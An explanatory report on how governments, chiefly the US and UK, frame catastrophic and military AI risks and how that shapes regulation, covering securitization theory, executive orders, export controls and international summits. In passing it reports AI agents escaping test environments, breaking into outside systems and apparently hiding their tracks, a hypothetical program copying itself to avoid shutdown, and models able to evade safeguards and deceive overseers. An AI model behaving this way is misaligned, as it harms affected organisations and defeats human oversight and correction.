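# How governments frame catastrophic and military risks from AI, and how that shapes regulation

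## Which risks are at issue, and what does it mean for a government to frame them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising images or planning. Since about 2023 several governments have treated it as a possible source of disasters on the scale of a war or a pandemic, but they disagree about what the disaster would be. Some officials describe a danger to all humanity, while others describe a weapon in an adversary's hands, a race to win, or a tool that armed forces should handle responsibly. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and military AI, which covers everything armed forces do with the technology, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. Since 29 September 2026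 the US executive branch has officially called AI "super intelligence" (SI), a term that does not imply superhuman ability.

### The dangers

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a small group with no trained virologist uses a model to guide it through making a pathogen. Officials often classify such cases under CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, even if nobody intended harm. For example, a program that runs a company's servers might copy itself elsewhere because staff are trying to switch it off.

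In military use, an AI targeting tool may list a hospital as a barracks. Worse, a warning system may classify an exercise as an attack while the other side's software reacts within seconds, leaving leaders minutes to decide about nuclear weapons. Structural harm builds slowly, without a single moment of crisis. A government might gradually replace with AI the clerks, analysts and soldiers whose cooperation it used to need, until nobody could stop it by refusing to cooperate.

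These risks overlap (a stolen model is first a security failure and then a misuse problem), but they need rules for different people. A law against misuse applies to users and buyers, a law on loss of control applies to developers, and a rule on military targeting applies to commanders. It is hard to say who a rule against the gradual concentration of power would apply to, particularly if the government is gaining that power.

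Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws and research and found that they differ on basic points. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, the term implies that people have no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not rule out recovery. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, read literally, covers a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

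Stix and colleagues instead divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They drew these categories from a plot of twelve scenarios by severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, since the scales are arbitrary and economic impact stands in for both measures. The degrees are still useful because officials who warn of loss of control could mean anything from a costly outage to human extinction.

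Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Extinction risk is narrower and refers to the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifies crises by how far a state can cope with them. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and at first exceeds what the state can manage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or in an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive. By this definition, the same outbreak could be a catastrophe for one country and a lesser disaster for a better-prepared one. Legislators need a more fixed standard, and each law sets its own threshold.

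CNAS also points out that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of problems the US government already treats as priorities, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial meltdown. Because officials are already responsible for those problems, the government can take up the AI variants more easily than the risk of extinction.

Officials apply the term "dual-use", which means having both civilian and military (or harmful) uses, to quite different things. A model is dual-use if its knowledge of biology helps both vaccine researchers and poisoners. A chip is dual-use because it can train a medical-imaging model or one that picks targets. A research finding can also be dual-use, as when a new method for spotting software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they have much less chance of stopping a model's weights (the file of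 numbers that training produces), and nobody can recall a finding after publication.

### Framing

Framing means describing an issue so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out more than others. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the account that many later researchers use, in which a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Its example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. Race framing is about as complete. It describes AI mainly as a contest between states in which falling behind is the chief danger, blames the rival and recommends building faster. It presents a regulator who wants to delay a release only as an obstacle.

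To show how much wording can matter, Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths, 400 for certain against a two-thirds chance of 600, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

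That striking result comes from a narrow test. The subjects read only a few sentences and saw no competing wording, whereas a ministry hears from lawyers, lobbyists and an opposition. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, and that counting words misses how prominent they are. For official documents, it therefore helps to separate breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share that set out detailed measures to address it.

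### Securitization

Securitization is a kind of framing that presents an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures, outside the usual rules, seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to the United States. The theory has five parts: a thing to protect (the "referent object"), an existential threat to it, an actor who declares the threat, an audience that accepts or rejects the claim, and an exceptional measure.

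A minister might tell parliament that a rival's AI will soon defeat the country's defences, and ask for power to seize private data centres without a court order. Here the minister is the actor, parliament is the audience, the rival's AI is the threat, the nation is what needs protecting, and seizure is the measure. If parliament refuses, the minister has made a "securitizing move", but the securitization has failed.

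The theory does not consider whether a threat is real, since an audience can accept a false alarm or ignore a real danger. This makes it useful for studying speeches but less useful for deciding what to do. Audiences are also a weak check on claims about AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), argues that abstract threats meet little resistance when people have no direct experience to compare them with. That is plausible, though people may also dismiss a danger they cannot picture.

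Officials can talk about security in two ways. Threat-based framing names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based framing concerns diffuse possible harms, often with no enemy, and supports precaution and routine regulation, such as safety margins and monitoring. Officials can also treat AI as a matter of ordinary politics, to be traded off against other goods, as much of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of 2021 does. Ministers defended leaving AI to the existing regulators of areas such as finance, medicines and data protection, partly because its harms were often extensions of older ones, and asked whether this arrangement needed fewer rules, more rules or neither.

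Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see drawbacks in both kinds of security language. Threat language lets governments skip normal procedure and divert resources towards narrow strategic aims. Risk language can make insecurity feel permanent. They still prefer risk language, and would like AI to end up in ordinary politics, because they think that route suits cooperation between states. They support this preference more with argument than with evidence of outcomes, since their coding of 25 American texts covers how people spoke, not which language led to better rules. Their observation that much AI regulation needs no security language is better supported, because aviation and pharmaceutical firms already report test results to the state without a declared emergency.

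### When the thing under threat is humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the threat is to humanity as a whole rather than to one state. The term comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). Their school had held that most securitization happens between states, because states easily cast each other as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world struggles to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver asked whether more securitization happens above the level of states than the school had allowed.

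The political scientist Nathan Sears used this idea to explain why great powers can fail to put humanity first. His 2023 dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, compared the attempt at international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. Sears argued that because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on the great powers, which put humanity first only when the narrative about humanity's survival prevails over the one about national survival. Which narrative prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic security actors have over their audiences, and what leaders believe about the threat. Three cases are limited evidence for the theory, and the AI case was unfinished.

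Later work has added to this account and questioned it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) returns to the atomic bomb. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, attributes the failure partly to disagreement, when the weapon was new, about whether it was an existential threat at all. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) answered an earlier article by Sears by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The worry is fair, because a government that claims to act for everyone can claim a lot of authority.

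The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) announced the best-known attempt to speak for humanity about AI, a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics replied that speculation about the future would distract from harms already under way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, which seems only half right. The signatories plainly wanted to protect humanity, but they named no adversary and asked for no particular measure.

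British officials referred to existential risks from AI slightly before that sentence appeared. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on 24 May after Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, lists risks running from disinformation to "existential threats". In its 2021 strategy, the government had already promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously.

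The statement did give politicians wording to repeat. Von der Leyen (2023), President of the European Commission, quoted it in full to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then called for a global expert panel like the one on climate, and for quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement.

### From a frame to a rule

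Between a description in a speech and a clause in a law lie several choices, and the description can sway each of them.

Governments usually choose a lead agency early, and ministers tend to give a problem to the agency that already handles similar ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that as American officials came to see AI as a security matter, the Department of Homeland Security became more involved, including its offices for weapons of mass destruction and for cybersecurity.

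The agency then decides what to measure, and will probably choose what it already knows how to measure. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur near each other in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. For the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, it was "stability". Inspectors certifying an AI system as safe could therefore be checking quite different things in each place. The comparison is somewhat loose because it sets statutes beside executive orders and diplomatic initiatives, so some of the contrast may come from the type of document.

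Officials next choose a regulatory instrument. Licences suit hazards that a few known firms control, and tests suit those that show in a model's behaviour. Export controls presuppose a foreign rival, whose cooperation a treaty would need. Finally, officials decide what to keep secret. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme. Outsiders can then no longer check whether the threat was as described, and the frame becomes hard to change.

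Influence can also run the other way, from existing institutions to how a government frames AI. Guo and Zhang think this happened in Europe, where officials already had a system for certifying products and understood AI through it. If so, the agency may shape both the wording and the rule.

Security language can also justify exceptional measures that exempt AI from rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a nearly irresistible case against meaningful regulation. Amazon, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that policies for "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security.

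### One model, described three ways

If a company trained a frontier model that gives expert help with laboratory biology, officials could plausibly handle it in any of these ways.

| | A biosafety hazard | An asset to keep from a rival | A danger to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thing to protect | Public health | The nation's lead | Humanity |
| Lead agency | Health or homeland security | Defence, intelligence, trade | Foreign ministries, with scientists |
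| What they measure | How far the model helps a novice make a pathogen | How hard the weights are to steal | Whether people can still correct or stop such models anywhere |
| Instrument | Test before release; screening of DNA orders | Export control; security rules for developers | Treaty with inspections |
| What stays secret | The most dangerous answers | Weights, methods, most test results | As little as possible, since other states must verify |

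The routes overlap more than their labels suggest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that a state that limits a model's help with biology to protect itself also protects its neighbours, and that guarding the model's weights against China also keeps them from criminals. As a precedent, they cite states that gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. Yet describing the model as an asset also encourages governments to militarise it and to race less cautiously. In an extreme case, a state that fears falling behind permanently might strike its rival's data centres.

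The descriptions conflict most directly over whether to share the test results. A health official who learned that the model could help a novice make a pathogen would want hospitals and foreign governments to know, while an official guarding a lead over a rival would prefer to keep the model's capabilities secret.

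## How has the United States described the danger, and what did it then do?

Presidents have set most American policy on frontier models, because Congress had passed no general law on them by October 2026. Presidents act through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it, so the official account of the danger can change quickly.

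| Date | Step | Danger in view | Who took charge | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Many, from biotechnology and hacking to discrimination | Commerce, with most other agencies | Developers of the largest models report training and test results |
| January 2025 | Trump's revocation and a new order | Rules that slow American developers | White House advisers | A new national plan |
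| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Losing a race | Most agencies | Fewer rules, more data centres, exports |
| 11 December 2025 | Order on state AI laws | Conflicting state rules | Justice and Commerce | Lawsuits and pressure over funding |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on AI innovation and security | Hacking with advanced models | National Security Agency, Treasury, Homeland Security | Secret benchmarks, voluntary early access |
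| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models that stray | The companies | Internal controls and outside audits |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Not being first | Director of National Intelligence | A report within 120 days |

### Many risks, then one race

Joe Biden's administration first secured promises from leading developers, who agreed in 2023 to test the safety and security of their systems before releasing them, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Biden's executive order of October 2023 then required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they trained the models and what their tests found. Biden listed biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the "most pressing security risks". The order also covered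 privacy, discrimination by algorithms and disruption to jobs, and it applied mainly to the government itself, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The Commerce Department set up a small body, the US AI Safety Institute, to test models that companies agreed to share.

Other parts of the government wrote about AI differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells gathered 25 texts from federal bodies, technical organisations and the press, tagged passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared. In Biden's order, "risk" made up 42.24 percent of the tags, "regulation" 20.32 percent and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization"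 made up 10.67 percent and "regulation" 3.34 percent, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. In a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" reached 43.7 percent. A 2024 statement by Secretary of State Antony Blinken contained no security language.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that security and defence bodies tend to speak of threats, while civilian departments speak of risks. They also find that scientists' statements used "catastrophic" with an urgency that the domestic government texts lacked. The descriptions of humanity as the thing to protect came mostly from people outside government.

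The sample of 25 texts, spread over three kinds of author, is too small to support a strong claim about institutions, because a single document often represents a whole institution. The Congressional Research Service is not a defence body, and its report was about AI and national security, so the topic may explain the vocabulary better than the institution does. The article also gives no measure of whether a second reader would have tagged the passages the same way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise a rival explanation, that threat language came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and risk language from Biden's, but they call it inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was fairly mild.

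Trump's return was a rough test of the two explanations, because the president changed while the institution stayed the same. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and within days signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed on 23 July. On the same day Trump created a programme to finance sales of American AI abroad, which AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) summarises. In a November order on scientific research, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance". The change of president evidently changed the White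 House's language a great deal, though a single handover is limited evidence.

The Action Plan still addressed the older worries. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But these were a few items in a long programme for building AI faster.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to use federal broadband money as leverage. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the order almost identical in substance to a leaked draft and open to the same legal objections. In March 2026 the White House continued the effort by proposing a framework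 for national legislation to Congress. Judging by these documents, officials' concern had shifted since 2023 from what a developer's model might do to whether a state legislature might slow the developer down.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview unsettled this position. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own makers, in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how officials reacted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned financial executives to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, the director of the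 National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

It is not surprising that the administration responded to the threat of hacking when it had not responded to general warnings about AI. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could wreak havoc on the banks, people familiar with the matter told Mint, and protecting the banks was already his job. CNAS had pointed to this kind of overlap between a risk from AI and an official's existing duties.

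*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports, from a leaked copy, that the draft order left out the licensing idea and included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer defences. Developers could choose whether to show a powerful model to the government before release, for up to 90 days. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way.

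David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source quoted in the article dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", a doomer being someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. But the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both favoured the system, according to Fortune (2026). Trump's movement was also divided, and days earlier his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing compulsory.

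The accounts of who swayed the president rest largely on anonymous officials, but Trump gave his own reason publicly. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. According to CSIS, the main change was a reduction from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting America's lead to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but then concedes that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". Nearly all of these concern hacking. The text does not mention pathogens or models that act against their operators' wishes.

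Under the order, several agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Trump also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, which the White House had launched by late July. He told prosecutors to prioritize cases against hackers who use AI.

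Analysts disagreed about how much the order changed. GMF's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called it a small but meaningful shift, because the White House now accepted that government could help promote security. CSIS expected little practical difference, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Levi and colleagues thought that the voluntary scheme might become firmer, and that companies that stayed out could be at a disadvantage when bidding for government contracts.

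A sharper criticism, published in Just Security, is that the government and a willing developer could keep a model from everyone but trusted partners indefinitely, on the basis of a secret test. The order's text seems to allow this, although either side could still withdraw. Its 30-day review comes before release to trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often said, and it sets no limit on how long a model can stay with those partners afterwards. The choice of agency also matters because CAISI, a civilian body, could publish its findings, whereas the NSA's benchmark is secret, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies or whether a model crossed it.

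### Extinction warnings and a voluntary pact

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from test environments and broke into outside companies' systems, and in one case appeared to hide their tracks. More than 1,300 computer scientists called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the pace of development, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. These people were worried about the models themselves, which the June order did not address.

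On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and said he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Sanger and Volz report the exchange in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, and found a similar attitude among officials under him. At a conference that month, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, talked about keeping the technology away from "people who would do us harm, our adversaries" and did not directly address the escaped agents. Michael Garcia, who had left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, said officials who wanted to do more had "a fear of getting ahead of the president".

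In securitization theory's terms, the scientists had made a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, and the audience that mattered most had rejected it. Trump answered a question about everyone's survival with a statement about the nation's position. Sears thought the contest between these two concerns would decide such cases.

Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001, which held that even a remote chance of Al Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon required the government to act. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Nobody can say whether that estimate is right, and many computer scientists think such warnings are inflated. But the size of the estimate cannot fully explain the different responses, because Cheney also had an enemy to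 name, unlike the people warning about loss of control.

The White House did respond nineteen days after Trump's remark. On 29 September he and six executives, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems unintentionally
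- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

The accord covers more dangers than the June order did. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord's first layer includes monitoring a model's "alignment", meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The federal government had therefore acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, at least in its milder forms, though only in a non-binding document. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and its signatories say only that the measures could become law over time. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing.

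*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) read the pact as making self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out that Biden had brokered similar promises in 2023, when the models were much weaker. They also note that states had meanwhile begun to legislate on transparency, incident reporting and, in Illinois, safety audits, and that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

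Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its share offering, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This was blunter than what the government told the public.

### A new name, a task force and a testing centre without a head

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He had used the phrase at the United Nations a week earlier and argued that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's stated purpose is to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues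 order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* described the aim as improving AI's public image, at a time when 71 percent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

The new term is an unusually open piece of framing, and so far it has changed no rule. It covers exactly what existing law already calls artificial intelligence, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations or contracts. National Law Review (2026) warned companies that searching new federal documents for "artificial intelligence" may now miss rules that apply to them. A bigger change could come through Congress. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition, and one based on advanced capabilities could widen or narrow the reach of every law that uses the old definition.

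The name is also confusing. Under the order, a federal agency would use it for a chatbot that helps people renew their passports, while researchers who warn of extinction commonly use nearly the same word, "superintelligence", for a future system far more capable than any human.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump's post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, gave the group the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence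 Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will probably examine how companies report breaches and hacks involving AI, which would be a direct response to the events of the summer. But Clayton described the stakes in terms of a race, saying "The risk of not being first is high."

Putting an intelligence chief in charge may affect what the public learns. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy, and that this pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. The trade commission chair's presence is some evidence against that, since consumer protection is part of the commission's work.

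The civilian testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had meanwhile become weaker. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Members of Congress began asking in August why its public reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

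Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it attention and money. Either could happen, but outsiders have little way of telling which while the centre publishes nothing. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep their promises in the accord, though CAISSI would be the obvious body to do it.

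### Compulsion, when the worry was a foreign user

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump had ruled out licensing under his new order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licensing requirement on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

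Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, three days after Fable went on public sale.

Mayer Brown's lawyers found little precedent for the letter. Lutnick relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to control remote access. The lawyers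 thought the danger of foreign spies using the models had a factual basis, but nobody had previously used it to justify a licence requirement for all foreigners.

This is the closest American case to what securitization theory calls an exceptional measure. Officials named adversaries, acted urgently and bypassed the usual procedure. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

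Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the export controls on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later, after what Lutnick called an evaluation of "the diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in the same weeks OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI may not have regarded the request as entirely voluntary, because the government had just shut down a competitor's product.

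Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, arguing that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. When Lutnick wrote his letter, the June order had already promised a process, but agencies still had most of their 60 days left to build it.

Officials were less consistent about chips. In June, Schneider (2026) pointed out in *Emergency Pod* that Canadians could not use the two models, while loopholes still let the chips that make such models go to China. The administration had earlier declined to enforce a Biden-era rule from January 2025 that would have extended export controls to model weights. Commerce imposed the licence on Anthropic, but according to AGORA it also evaluates proposals under the 2025 programme to sell American AI abroad, so one department was both promoting and restricting AI exports.

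## How did Britain and the international summits move from "safety" to "security"?

Since 2023, Britain and a series of other summit hosts have tried to get many governments to sign the same description of what could go wrong with AI. Governments named catastrophic harm in 2023, had almost stopped mentioning it by early 2025, and returned to loss of control in November 2026 under the heading of "safety and security". These texts are not legally binding, unlike the licence that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic. They also hardly mention armed forces.

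| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Military use | Who signed | What they undertook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Named | Named, as "issues of control" | Absent | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study the risks together and write their own policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Named in detail | Absent | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work on risk thresholds |
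| Paris, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | To cooperate on access, sustainability and trust |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 87 countries and two organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | To take note of voluntary schemes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Large-scale damages" | Named | Not among the priority risks | Six countries and ten companies, without the US, UK or China | To build a common system for testing models and reporting incidents |

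### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called AI "the greatest breakthrough of our own time" and promised people peace of mind that governments would keep them safe.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments attributed the gravest risks to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". No later summit text backed by both the United States and China has described the risks in such strong terms.

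The governments' promises were modest by comparison. They "resolved" to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also set no threshold for what counts as catastrophic. A government could therefore keep its commitments without passing any law. The declaration lists many areas where AI is already used, including housing and justice, but omits the armed forces. This omission probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same document.

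On the second day a smaller group went slightly further. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement, reports that ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. The group did not include China, but it did include the United States, Google and Meta, which is relevant to the comparison with 2026.

In Seoul six months later, ministers wrote of "severe" rather than catastrophic risks and described them much more precisely. The texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describe two kinds of dangerous model. One could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without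 permission. Both descriptions are specific enough for an engineer to design a test, whereas "issues of control" was too vague to test.

The more precise wording also narrowed the scope. Ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which excludes a model that an army builds for its own use. The weapons passage concerns terrorists and other non-state groups. For states, ministers only reaffirmed the existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

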